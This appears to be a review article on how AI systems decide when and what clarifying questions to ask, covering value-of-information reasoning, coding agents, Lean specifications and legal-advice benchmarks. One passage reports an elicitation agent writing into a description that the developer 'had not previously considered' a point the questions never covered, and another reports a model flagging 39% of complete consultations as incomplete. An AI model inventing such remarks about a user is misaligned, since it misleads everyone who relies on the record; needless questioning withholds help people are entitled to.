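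Suppose the adviser asks, and the client says vindication. Trial is now the better choice, with an expected result of 0.80. The adviser considers a second question whose answer is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the first. If the client says vindication again, trial remains the better choice. If she says certainty, the two answers cancel out and both options are back at 0.65. Neither answer gives the adviser a reason to prefer settlement, so the second question has a value of zero, although it yields 0.18 bits of information. A rule based only on the next question's value stops here, even if asking is free.

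But there is still a 20% chance that she wants certainty. If she does, going to trial gives her 0.4 instead of the 0.7 she could have had, a regret of 0.3. The worst-case regret was also 0.3 before the first question, so her answer made the worst case less likely but no less bad. Under a more cautious stopping rule based on worst-case regret, the system would keep asking questions.

Asking two more questions also raises the expected result from 0.80 to about 0.83, because the adviser would switch to settlement if both answers favored certainty. The next question has no value by itself, so a system that evaluates one question at a time would not detect this gain.

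The cautious rule also needs a limit, because as long as every answer might be wrong, the worst-case regret stays at 0.3 and the adviser never stops asking. One remedy is to ignore any possibility with a probability below, say, 5%. After two answers in a row for vindication, there is still a 6% chance that the client wants certainty, so the adviser would ask again. A third such answer lowers the chance to 1.5%, and the adviser could stop. The right limit depends on how bad the mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it.

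### Where the probabilities come from

The settlement example uses assumed probabilities, but a working system has to estimate them. Dong and colleagues prompt a language model for them directly. The model assigns a probability to each possibility for what the user wants, predicts the likely answers to each question, and revises those probabilities as if the user had given each answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also weights candidate interpretations by probability to estimate the value of answering now.

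Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games with animals and diseases, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task. It did worse when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing games, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty was 0.05 per question. When the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, whereas asking nothing would have scored 0. A system with accurate estimates would not have asked questions whose penalty exceeded their benefit.

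Another approach is to measure disagreement between models. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer the same request, groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy. It repeats this after a simulated reply to each possible question and picks the question that reduces the entropy most. This works less well if the models share a mistaken assumption about what the user wants, since their answers will then agree.

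*INFOGATHERER* (2026) describes a system that takes its probabilities from documents, such as medical textbooks and legal reference works. These documents are often vague. A guideline might list a cough as a sign of flu or COVID without favoring either, and a model that must give each illness a probability would probably give them equal ones. The result would look the same as if there were good evidence that the two are equally likely. InfoGatherer instead uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which can assign belief to a group of possibilities. It might put 0.7 on "flu or COVID" and leave 0.3 uncommitted among flu, COVID and an allergy.

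The system first asks questions that break up such groups, then questions that decide between the remaining candidates. To decide when to stop, it divides each group's belief equally among its members, which gives flu 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 in this example. It answers once one candidate reaches 0.85 and abstains if none has after 15 turns.

The researchers removed details from 211 bar exam questions and 1,273 medical exam questions, and a simulated client or patient revealed the details when asked. With the model gpt-5-nano, the results were:

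| Method | Legal: correct | Medical: correct | Legal: turns | Medical: turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model decides for itself whether to ask | 17.1% | 41.6% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Model repeatedly rates its own confidence | 27.2% | 59.1% | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| Model plans ahead by simulating dialogues | 32.8% | 63.8% | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| Documents with ordinary probabilities | 61.3% | 67.5% | 6.2 | 8.3 |
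| InfoGatherer | 66.5% | 69.3% | 5.9 | 7.4 |

Most of the improvement on the legal questions comes from the documents and the structured calculation, which the version with ordinary probabilities also uses. Dempster-Shafer theory adds about five percentage points, or 11 of the 211 questions. The weakest method scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so something other than poor questions must have lowered its score. The gaps between methods also depend on the model. With Qwen3 32B, the planning method scored 60.8% on the legal questions and InfoGatherer scored 64.3%.

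These are also tests of fact-finding. Each question has one correct answer, whatever the client or patient wants. In one published example, the task is to give the normal pressures in the right ventricle of a patient's heart. These are in any textbook, and nothing the patient could add would change them.

### Training a model to ask

Calculating the gain from every possible question is slow, so some researchers train a model to produce good questions directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to ask questions on behalf of AI agents that handle customer requests for a shop or an airline. The reward is how much the answer raises the probability that the model assigns to the customer's true goal. In training, a simulated customer reveals details only in response to specific questions, because otherwise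 the model could earn the reward with vague ones.

The trained model asked 1.2 questions per task and raised the average success rate across five agents from 23.6% without clarification to 27.3%. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the rate slightly, to 23.0%. Most of the improvement came from the airline tasks, where the average gain was 5.4 points, or fewer than three of the 50 tasks. One agent succeeded 17.8% of the time with the trained model's help and 18% when it had the customer's full goal from the start, so it had little left to gain from questions.

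The reward rises only when the model assigns a higher probability to the true goal, while entropy also falls when the model becomes confident in a wrong one. The researchers could calculate the reward only because they already knew the goal. The reward depends on the probability of the goal's whole wording, so it doesn't reflect the difference in consequences between getting a shirt's color wrong and getting a flight's date wrong.

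*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* describes a method that doesn't explicitly calculate uncertainty. The researchers took written profiles of film fans, removed one detail at a time, and trained a model to ask the question that would recover it. After the model asked a simulated user up to ten questions, the overlap between the rebuilt profile and the original rose from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a standard measure of shared wording. However, a high overlap doesn't guarantee a good recommendation.

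### Where the calculation fails

Like any choice task, OPEN can't detect a consideration that is missing from its features. Suppose someone reads anything about their home town, whatever the topic. None of OPEN's 990 comparisons can reveal this, and the system's uncertainty about the ten weights may still shrink as the answers come in. Likewise, if the client in the settlement example mainly wants to keep her name out of the newspapers, an adviser will never discover this by asking her to choose between vindication and certainty.

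*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) criticizes OPEN for letting a language model invent the features, which may not predict real decisions. GUIDE's own system for choosing investments takes its starting features and assumptions from a survey of investors, and it can add features during the conversation. Its regret, averaged over five types of simulated investor, was 0.278 after one question, compared with 0.678 for OPEN, and fell to 0.038 after five questions. The comparison is not entirely fair, since GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and OPEN on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. But GUIDE's regret after one question rose above 0.44 without the survey data and the search for new features, which suggests that they helped.

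For some investors, GUIDE's recommendations improved and then got worse as the questions continued. Tiwari and colleagues suggest a late question that looks informative can still make a good estimate worse. They recommend stopping once the estimate settles.

People can catch some wrong inferences if they can see them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method in which people see what the model would infer from each choice after they make it, and then confirm or edit that inference. Someone who picked an article because it mentioned their home town could then point out that the topic did not affect their choice.

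Unstable answers are harder to deal with. OPEN allows for some randomness in each choice but assumes that the weights stay fixed. In the repeated kidney surveys, some people's preferences seemed to drift between sessions. Errors may also be related to each other, although the settlement example assumed they were independent. If the client misunderstands what a trial involves, she may give the same mistaken answer three times, and the adviser will be 98.5% sure of it. And if she forms her preference while answering, a question that nudges her toward vindication will make her later answers more consistent, which the system would record as falling uncertainty.

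The values in the settlement table are also preferences, so they have to be elicited too. Dong and colleagues set the stakes themselves, with 1 point for a correct animal and 10 for a correct disease, but a client doesn't start with a number for how much vindication is worth. Rough values may still be enough to decide whether to ask. If a trial were worth 0.8 instead of 0.9 to a client who wants vindication, a perfectly reliable answer would still be worth 0.10.

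Overconfident models ask too few questions. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis. They may be even less accurate for preferences. *BED-LLM* (2025) used information gain to choose questions for 200 simulated film fans and produced better-rated recommendations than prompting alone, but it warns that language models may struggle to estimate their uncertainty about something as abstract as preferences.

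Suppose the adviser in the settlement example is a language model that assigns a 95% probability to the client wanting vindication, although only half of such clients do. The model estimates that a trial is worth 0.875 and that a perfectly reliable answer would raise this to 0.89, a gain of only 0.015. If asking a question reduces the value of the outcome by 0.02, the model recommends a trial without asking, although at the true rate of 50% the answer would have been worth 0.15.

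## Software: turning a vague request into a specification

A program has to do something in every case, including cases its user never mentioned. If a request leaves a detail open, whoever writes the program settles it, deliberately or not. For example, someone who asks for the average of two whole numbers hasn't said whether or how to round the result for 0 and 1. Software is also convenient for testing whether asking users questions helps, because researchers can check the resulting programs automatically.

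### From a request to a Lean specification

*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking questions first helps a model write formal specifications in Lean, a language whose statements a computer can check. Each specification has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines the outputs that count as correct.

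Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the elicitation agent. It read a request, listed the decisions that the request left open, and asked up to three questions, or up to ten in a separate set of runs. Another instance of the same model played the developer who made the request. The agent then rewrote the request in plain English to include the answers, and a second model translated the rewritten request into Lean. For comparison, the second model also translated the original request.

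One task asked for the average of two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$. From the original request, GPT-5.6 wrote this postcondition:

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; 2 \cdot \text{result} \;\le\; a + b + 1$$

For 1 and 0, this range accepts both 0 and 1 as the average. In the run with questions, the agent asked whether the postcondition should be a range like this or an exact equation with a particular division operation. The simulated developer wanted exact integer division, which gives 0 here. The agent put that in its description, and GPT-5.6 wrote $\text{result} = (a+b)/2$, which passed every check.

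This is an improvement, since the first version allowed an output the developer didn't want. But the agent phrased a question about rounding as a question about notation. Someone who doesn't know Lean could more easily have answered "Should the average of 0 and 1 be 0 or 1?"

### Mixed results

Allaham and colleagues used the 189 tasks of the Verina benchmark, 108 basic and 81 advanced. They counted a specification as correct only if it was valid Lean and checks confirmed that it ruled out wrong outputs without ruling out right ones. The table shows the share of correct specifications, with the change in percentage points and its 95% interval in brackets.

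| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (also asked the questions) | 60.3% | 57.7% (−2.6; −10.1 to +4.8) | 56.1% (−4.2; −12.2 to +3.7) |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% (+6.3; 0.0 to +12.7) | 65.6% (+6.3; 0.0 to +12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% (+4.8; −0.5 to +10.1) | 64.6% (+4.8; −1.1 to +10.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% (+0.5; −5.8 to +6.9) | 60.3% (−3.2; −10.6 to +4.2) |

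Accuracy fell when Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs. The pairing with GPT-5.6 had the best result. With up to three questions, it solved 24 tasks it had previously failed and failed 12 it had previously solved, a net gain of 12. Even here, the interval starts at about zero (p = 0.065), and every other interval clearly includes zero. The differences between rows are also hard to interpret because the researchers ran a new dialogue for each pairing, so GPT-5.6 may have received better descriptions than Sonnet 5 did.

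With up to ten questions, the GPT-5.6 pairing's score on the advanced tasks rose from 42.0% (34 tasks) to 50.6% (41 tasks). Allaham and colleagues give no interval for this gain. Some of it could be luck, because it is the largest gain among eight comparisons on advanced tasks, and in another of the eight, Sonnet 5 lost 12.3 points.

### How a clarified requirement gets lost

Each answer has to be translated correctly twice, first into the English description and then into Lean. A longer description gives the second model more conditions to express and more chances to make a mistake. When Sonnet 4.6 did both translations with up to three questions, the number of valid Lean specifications fell from 162 to 147, while the share of those that were correct rose from 70% to 74%. The descriptions may have been better but harder to translate, though the two percentages cover different sets of tasks.

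Most of the damage was to the postconditions. In one task, GPT-5.6 originally required the output to match a filtered list exactly. After the questions, it replaced this requirement with conditions on the output's items and their order, which let a wrong output through. Such conditions can, for instance, accept a list that leaves out a duplicate item.

Some gains don't reflect a better understanding of the request either. Another task was to find the longest sequence of characters that two lists both start with. Gemini's specification from the original request appears to be correct, but the checker returned "unknown" on 6 of 16 postcondition checks, which counts as a failure. After three questions, Gemini wrote an equivalent version that the checker could confirm.

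In its description of the same task, the agent also wrote that the developer "had not previously considered" whether to state that the answer is unique, though none of the three questions had covered this. The invented remark did no harm here, but one about a client's wishes could mislead everyone who later relies on the description, so it makes sense to have the client read it before anyone builds from it.

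### A developer who has the answer key

The simulated developer's prompt contained the reference specification, a working program and the test inputs. It prohibited Lean code and formulas but allowed a description in ordinary language. When the agent asked how many conditions the postcondition for the shared opening should have and what they were, the developer listed all five.

Few people who ask for a program have a complete rule in mind before the first question, but this developer did, as did the simulated users with exact email patterns in the GATE study. Allaham and colleagues present their study as a test of whether information gets from the developer into the Lean code, and don't claim that the gains would carry over to people. They propose hiding parts of the reference and adding inconsistent answers to see how fast performance drops. They also didn't compare the agent's questions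 with a standard list, so it is unclear whether the agent chooses its questions well.

### Asking what separates the candidate programs

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, choose questions by information gain, as OPEN does. A language model writes several programs that all fit the request. It then proposes several questions, and the method picks the one whose answer would best separate the programs.

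Their opening example is a request for a function that searches for an item in a list. Here are four programs that fit it, with their outputs for two searches of the list [3, 5, 3] (positions count from 0):

| Program | Search for 3 | Search for 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns whether the item is present | True | False |
| Returns the first position, or None if there isn't one | 0 | None |
| Returns the first position, with no provision for a missing item | 0 | Error |
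| Returns every position | [0, 2] | [] |

If the four programs are equally likely, asking what the search for 3 should return yields 1.5 bits of information, because two programs give the same output. Asking about the search for 7 yields 2 bits and identifies the program. The more informative question is about the missing item, which the request didn't mention.

A yes-or-no question yields at most 1 bit of information. With eight equally likely programs, it yields 1 bit if four programs imply yes and four imply no, since either answer eliminates half of them. If the split is 7 to 1, the question yields only 0.54 bits, because the answer identifies the right program one time in eight and eliminates just one program the other seven times.

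The method suits software because a computer can run each candidate program, so the language model doesn't have to predict what it does. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat all the candidates as equally likely, since the model's probabilities may be wrong for a particular user. In a game of guessing animals, this worked better than using the model's probabilities.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* then tests the method on coding problems, where the answers came from running the correct program. Its appendix gives the results by number of questions. On 47 competition problems, about 35% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were correct before any questions. After four yes-or-no questions, 62.9% were correct if the model simply wrote the questions and 75.3% if the method selected them. When the questions asked for the expected output instead, the figures were 75.1% and 87.2%. On an easier set of problems,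 selecting the questions improved the same model's final accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Some of this improvement comes from the answers serving as worked examples, which can help a model solve a problem even when the request is clear. If every candidate program treats "Apple" and "apple" as different words, a question about capital letters won't distinguish between the programs. The method also doesn't determine whether a request is ambiguous or when to stop asking questions.

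### Coding agents on underspecified requests

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested in *Ambig-SWE* whether coding agents notice when a request is missing information. They took 500 issues (bug reports and similar requests) from software projects on GitHub and had GPT-4o remove much of the detail. A simulated user answered the agents' questions using the full text.

When the researchers required the agents to ask questions, the share of issues they resolved rose by up to 74% relative to working from the shortened text alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with the full text, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. But the agents rarely asked without encouragement. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed full and shortened issues and varied the instructions:

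| Model | Instruction | Shortened issues on which it failed to ask | Full issues on which it asked anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May ask if anything is unclear | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Questions are critical to success | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Questions are critical to success | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

Llama generated questions about nearly everything and Qwen generated none, so neither model's output distinguished complete requests from incomplete ones. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

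When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions, Sonnet 4 asked about four per issue and Qwen about six, and they obtained similar amounts of information. Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. This spares users questions they may be unable to answer, such as which file contains the error. *ClarEval* (2026), another test of coding agents, also penalizes redundant questions. The details missing from Vijayvargiya and colleagues' shortened issues were largely facts, such as error messages and code snippets, so their experiment provides little evidence about learning what users value.

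Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, come closer to ordinary client work. They built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent interviews a simulated client for as long as it likes and then builds the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, with 67% of its projects passing every test (95% interval 58% to 76%). For two weaker models, the researchers also measured what the questions contributed:

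| Model | No questions | After questions | Full requirements from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The gains are large partly because the tests require particular commands and file formats, which an agent can hardly guess. Agents had instructions to ask about these. An agent that asked no questions could therefore fail a project even if it understood what the client wanted the software for.

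Li, Wang and colleagues also quizzed each agent on the requirements in a separate run, so that the quiz couldn't affect the software. The answers help show whether a requirement was lost before or during coding. Depending on the model, agents answered incorrectly on 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, the agent answered correctly but its code failed the test.

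Unlike human clients, the simulated client again had the complete requirements and another model to check each of its replies for accuracy before the agent saw it.

### Studies with programmers

Two small studies had people play the user. TiCoder, the tool in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), shows programmers tests, each an example input and output, that some candidate programs pass and others fail. For instance, if someone asks for the elements that two lists share, a test can check whether they want an element that occurs twice in both lists to appear once or twice in the result. The programmer accepts the test, rejects it or marks the behavior as undefined, and TiCoder discards the programs that don't fit the answer.

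In the study, 15 professional developers judged whether AI-generated code was correct. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that they judged correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it (p < 0.001) and found the work less demanding. This is evidence that questions help people check code. The better-known result, an average gain of 46 percentage points in code accuracy, comes from a separate experiment with an idealized simulated user.

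*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 programmers who added features to existing software. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about the design, gives arguments for both answers, keeps the decisions in an editable list, and turns each one into tests. In the paper's example, Nikos runs a conference and wants to restrict who can see what on each submission's page. Aporia asks whether to hide the reviewers' names from authors. The question reminds Nikos that he also wants to hide the authors' names from reviewers, and he adds this in a comment.

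Participants understood what the finished code did more accurately after using Aporia than after using an ordinary planning agent. That matters when they will keep using the program, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions. Aporia's questions worked best when they fitted how the programmer was already thinking and referred to the code.

### When something goes wrong

People usually describe what a program should do when everything works. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks for a faster checkout and doesn't mention what should happen if the payment provider stops responding. The program could reject the order and lose a sale, or accept it and risk never getting paid. It could also try the payment again and risk charging the customer twice. The owner may never have considered this trade-off.

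Comparing candidate programs is a good way to find such gaps, provided the candidates handle the failure differently. If they all reject the order, the comparison won't reveal the gap. An agent can guard against this by going through each point where the program relies on something outside its control and considering what happens if it fails. It doesn't need to ask the owner about every case, since many have a conventional answer that is easy to change later, but a double charge is worth asking about.

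A formal specification can leave the behavior for an edge case undecided. In one of the Lean tasks, the specification became correct once its precondition required a nonempty list, which leaves the behavior for an empty list undefined. That is reasonable if no other part of the software can send an empty list, but this is a fact about the software that the user may get wrong. TiCoder's "undefined" option carries the same risk, because a user may choose it either when the case can't occur or when they don't want to think about it.

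### When the people involved disagree

Nikos decides for everyone who will use his site. Some authors might want to know who reviewed their papers, while reviewers might want to criticize a senior colleague without being named. As the organizer, Nikos probably has the authority to settle this. But an employee who asks a coding agent to change a shared system may not have that kind of authority, even if they answer the agent's questions sincerely.

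Asking more people creates a different problem if the system treats their answers as evidence about a single preference. Suppose an author wants reviewers' names shown and a reviewer wants them hidden. The system would treat the two answers as cancelling out, like the client's conflicting answers in the settlement example, and might ask again, although neither person is in doubt. Questioning more authors than reviewers would then make it confident that the names should be shown.

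It would be better to record who wants what and why, and to find out who has the authority to decide. The reasons can show whether a compromise is possible. If the authors mainly worry about conflicts of interest, an administrator could check for those while the names stay hidden. If they object to anonymous criticism in principle, no page design will satisfy both groups, and the agent should take the disagreement to the organizer instead of choosing a side in the code.

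*Ambig-SWE*, *SWE-Clar* and the Lean study each use one simulated user with fixed requirements, so they can't show how agents handle such conflicts. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that different people may prefer different programs that meet the same requirements, but they use questions only to find further requirements.

### Choices people can't judge in advance

Some answers are unreliable because the person has nothing to look at yet. Kasibatla and colleagues describe a "gulf of envisioning", in which people using generative AI lack a concrete idea of what a correct result would look like. A shop owner might agree to an extra confirmation step at checkout, then find it too annoying to keep when she tries it on her phone.

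Conversations between real clients and freelancers suggest that some requirements emerge late. Li, Wang and colleagues found that, of the requirements that came up after the initial request, an average of 69% appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, measured by time, and 31% came later. Some clients may have needed to see a working version first, though the timing alone can't confirm this. The researchers left out design jobs that were hard to grade objectively. When a client changed a requirement, they kept only the final version, so their simulated client starts with requirements that the real client may have worked out along the way.

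When a feature is easy to change, an agent can build a rough version and ask afterwards. The owner's reaction to a checkout page is better evidence of what she wants than her prediction of that reaction. Some choices, such as deleting old customer records, are hard or impossible to undo, so the agent needs an answer before it acts. It can still make the question concrete by showing the owner a few of the records she would lose.

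A prototype can also influence the preference it is meant to reveal. If the owner sees only a three-page checkout, she may comment on the color of the buttons and never consider whether she wants a single page. Showing her both versions takes more work but gives her a chance to object to the layout.

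## Law: advice from incomplete accounts

A coding agent can find many missing details in the code, but a legal adviser depends much more on the client's account. Clients often don't know which parts of their story matter in law. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models cope with incomplete accounts, using 432 Chinese civil court judgments that cover 36 kinds of dispute, from divorces and unpaid wages to traffic accidents.

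### What people leave out

In a pilot study, 16 students, eight of them law students, wrote requests for legal advice based on 50 real cases. For each request, a student read the claims and facts of a case for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as the plaintiff, to ask whether the court would support their claims. Each case depended on two disputed points, and legal experts had identified the key facts for each.

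The students without legal training included 68.1% of the key details in their messages, while the law students included 86.6% in messages that were only slightly longer. Of the messages by students without legal training, 56% covered both disputed points and 20% covered neither.

People describing their own disputes may do better or worse than this. A plaintiff knows her case better than a student who has read about it for two minutes, but she may leave out facts that hurt her claim. The difference between the groups is more informative, since both worked from the same material. It suggests legal training helps people see which facts to mention. But with eight students per group, some of the difference could come from a few people's memory or diligence.

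Zhang and colleagues then gave the incomplete messages to three models, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Depending on the model, only 4.2% to 7.3% of responses flagged the information as inadequate, while 34% to 41% simply predicted the outcome. In one message, a farmer said that a woman's sheep had eaten his crops and he had taken one in retaliation. The police mediated, and the two signed a document. Days later, she took 500 bundles of cornstalks from his field. Kimi-K2.5's response was that he could "absolutely" sue her for their value. It included no question about the document, which might have given her the cornstalks.

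In addition to the 4.2% to 7.3%, the models dealt with the gap in another 27% to 35% of responses by discussing what would follow under different assumptions about the missing facts. For example, if a worker's account leaves unclear whether a boss or a foreman employed him, a model can explain whom to sue in either case. This works well when one fact is missing. With three missing facts that could each go two ways, the client has to work out which of eight possible situations applies, so it would be easier for the model to ask. All three models are older than the general-purpose models in the main experiment.

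### Three tasks

For the main experiment, the researchers produced two versions of a short consultation for each judgment. One contains the full facts, and the other omits facts on which the court's decision depended. A language model wrote the dialogues, and two legal experts corrected them. The models had three tasks:

- decide whether the consultation contains enough information for a legal assessment
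- ask a question that would bring out the missing facts
- predict whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the plaintiff's claims.

Claude Opus 5 did best of ten models on all three. It recognized 84% of incomplete consultations but treated 39% of complete ones as incomplete. Zhang and colleagues consider unnecessary questions the less serious error, because a premature judgment can mislead the client.

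When the researchers required Opus 5 to ask a question, it asked at least one useful question within two attempts in 74% of cases. The leading models did worst at asking useful questions when the dispute was about an amount, such as how much of a loan was still unpaid. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relevant figures may be scattered across the account.

A model can notice gaps well but ask about them poorly. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialized in Chinese law, noticed gaps better than all five general-purpose open models in the test, but most of those models asked better questions.

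### What the questions contributed

The researchers scored the predicted verdicts with a measure of agreement called quadratic weighted kappa. Here, a prediction that is one step off, such as "partly supported" for a claim the court dismissed, costs 1 point. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" costs 4. The score compares the total cost with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of the model's predictions}}{\text{cost expected if the same predictions were assigned to claims at random}}$$

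A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score of 0.5 means that the model's errors cost half as much as chance would. The three leading models had the following scores on the 657 claims, averaged over five runs:

| Condition | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete account, no questions | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
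| Model may ask up to three questions | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| Same, but the user's first relevant answer is vague | 0.478 | 0.447 | 0.402 |
| Same, but the user has to correct an answer | 0.450 | 0.435 | 0.388 |
| Three questions designed to find the missing facts | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Three questions designed to miss them | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| All facts from the start | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

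When Opus 5 could ask a simulated user up to three questions, its score rose from 0.431 to 0.518. With all the facts from the start, it scored 0.646, so asking questions closed about 40% of the gap. Eight of the ten models improved when they could ask questions, and the average gain across all ten was 0.041.

Even with all the facts, the models often disagreed with the courts. Real consultations are probably harder, because the facts in *LexPilot* are the ones the court established after examining both sides' evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to sue knows only their own side and can't be sure what the court will believe.

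### Questions that miss the disputed point

Zhang and colleagues also compared questions that uncover the missing facts with questions that don't. They gave each model the key facts and had it write questions that would either bring out those facts or avoid them. The same model then predicted the verdict from the resulting dialogue alone.

Opus 5 scored 0.431 without asking any questions. Its score rose to 0.557 when the questions brought out the missing facts and fell to 0.386 when they didn't. The other two models showed the same pattern. The researchers designed the unhelpful questions to miss those facts, so the result doesn't show how often models ask such questions on their own.

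When a question's value is calculated, an answer can never lower the expected result, because the adviser is free to ignore it. The models' scores fell, so they must have used the answers badly. The irrelevant details may have distracted them, or they may have treated the account as complete after three answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, asking more questions makes a system safer only if they are the right questions.

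### Users who hesitate or correct themselves

The simulated user in the main experiment answered every factual question promptly and, as far as possible, accurately. The researchers also tried two less cooperative versions. One gave a vague answer to the first relevant question and gave the fact only if the model followed up. The other gave an incomplete or mistaken answer, then corrected it in the next turn without being asked.

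Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.478 with the vague user and to 0.450 with the user who corrected a fact. With the latter, asking questions improved the prediction by only 0.019 over asking nothing, about as much as scores normally varied between runs. The drop to 0.450 is surprisingly large, since an adviser who replaced the wrong fact with the right one would have the same information as before.

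Both users were willing to give the correct facts, and neither tried to hide anything. Clients who deliberately conceal facts would be a harder test.

### Two systems for real services

*LexPilot* measures predictions of court verdicts, but legal services also need to decide whom they can help and which lawyer to send them to. In Missouri, tenants may wait for hours in a telephone queue to find out whether they qualify for free legal aid. *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) describes a pilot system that gives them a provisional answer first.

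The tenant describes the problem in their own words. GPT-4-turbo reads the description and the local legal aid organization's intake rules, then either replies that the tenant does or doesn't qualify, or asks a question. It can ask up to ten questions. Ordinary code checks fixed requirements such as location. The result is only a recommendation, and every tenant gets the organization's phone number.

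The rules differ a good deal between organizations. The researchers tested the same 16 scenarios against the rules of three organizations. By their reading, one should accept eight and another only two. GPT-4-turbo's first response matched the researchers' in 81% of the 48 combinations. Two of the nine mismatches were the researchers' mistakes. In one, a landlord had threatened to evict a tenant with a support animal. The researchers had marked the scenario for refusal, but the model asked which city the tenant lived in and whether the landlord had filed for eviction. In Kansas City, a tenant at risk of eviction qualifies even before the case reaches court.

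A wrong refusal is worse than an unnecessary question, because the tenant might give up on legal aid. The researchers designed the prompt with this in mind. The eight models' 384 responses included 83 unnecessary questions and 49 wrong acceptances, but only three wrong refusals.

An attorney reviewed 11 conversations in which a researcher played the tenant. The attorney judged the result correct in 73% but found that the model had missed useful questions in 63%. Steenhuis and Westermann think the attorney may have wanted enough detail to decide whether to take the case, whereas the system only had to establish whether the tenant met the minimum requirements.

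The second system, FETCH, helps the Oregon State Bar refer people to lawyers. It sorts each person's description into a legal category, such as bankruptcy or family law, and asks follow-up questions to refine the choice. Several inexpensive language models propose questions, and another merges them. *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) studies how well this works.

Staff at the bar complained about legal jargon, duplicate questions and questions that people had already answered. The researchers tried to fix this by rewriting the prompts. A language model acting as judge rated 90% of the resulting question sets acceptable, up from 83%. But an experienced attorney preferred questions from an earlier revision to those from the final one by 79 to 64, and most of the time she liked neither. Staff were much happier after the researchers replaced the small model GPT-5-nano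 with GPT-5, which they expected to cost about $300 a year.

To test whether the questions helped, Steenhuis and Harvey created 200 scenarios in which a hidden fact should change the category. For example, someone says they hurt their knee, which suggests a personal injury claim. The hidden fact is that they were stocking shelves at work when it happened, so they need a workers' compensation lawyer. A language model checked whether the hidden fact answered any of FETCH's questions. If it did, FETCH received the fact and chose a category again.

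FETCH asked a question that brought out the hidden fact in 138 scenarios, or 69%. The results varied greatly by type of case:

| What the hidden fact changes | Fact brought out (of 20) | Expected category afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the person is a tenant or a landlord | 19 | 18 |
| Whether an injury falls under workers' compensation | 19 | 5 |
| Whether the case is criminal or about a restraining order | 19 | 3 |
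| Whether the person needs help with bankruptcy or with collecting a debt | 9 | 8 |
| Whether an employment case involves a state agency hearing | 4 | 0 |
| Whether a family case involves domestic violence | 2 | 2 |

Across all types, FETCH reached the expected category in 65% of the cases where the fact came out, or 84% including cases where the category stayed the same and the researchers still counted it as correct. With the new information, FETCH corrected a wrong category 18 times and replaced a right one with a wrong one four times.

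The table shows two problems. In the domestic violence cases, FETCH rarely asked the right question but handled the answer correctly both times it got one. In the injury cases, it nearly always asked the right question but often kept the old category after receiving the fact that should have changed it. Better questions would fix only the first problem. Both results also depend on people answering truthfully, which is a strong assumption when the question is about abuse.

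### How the legal category decides which facts matter

Steenhuis and Harvey recall a client who told one of them, then a new attorney, that someone was harming her with a voodoo doll. This didn't sound like a legal problem. The attorney asked more questions, learned that a housemate was threatening the client with violence, and helped her get a restraining order. If the attorney had settled on an explanation after the client's first sentence, the later questions would probably have been about the doll.

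A fact matters in law because a rule refers to it, so an adviser needs some idea of which rule applies before asking for details. Suppose the person with the injured knee slipped on a wet floor. In an ordinary injury claim, the adviser would ask who spilled the water and whether the owner knew about it. In a workers' compensation claim, fault usually matters much less, and the adviser would ask whether the person was on shift and when they told their employer. An adviser who wrongly assumes an ordinary injury claim could ask many sensible questions about the floor without learning that the person worked there.

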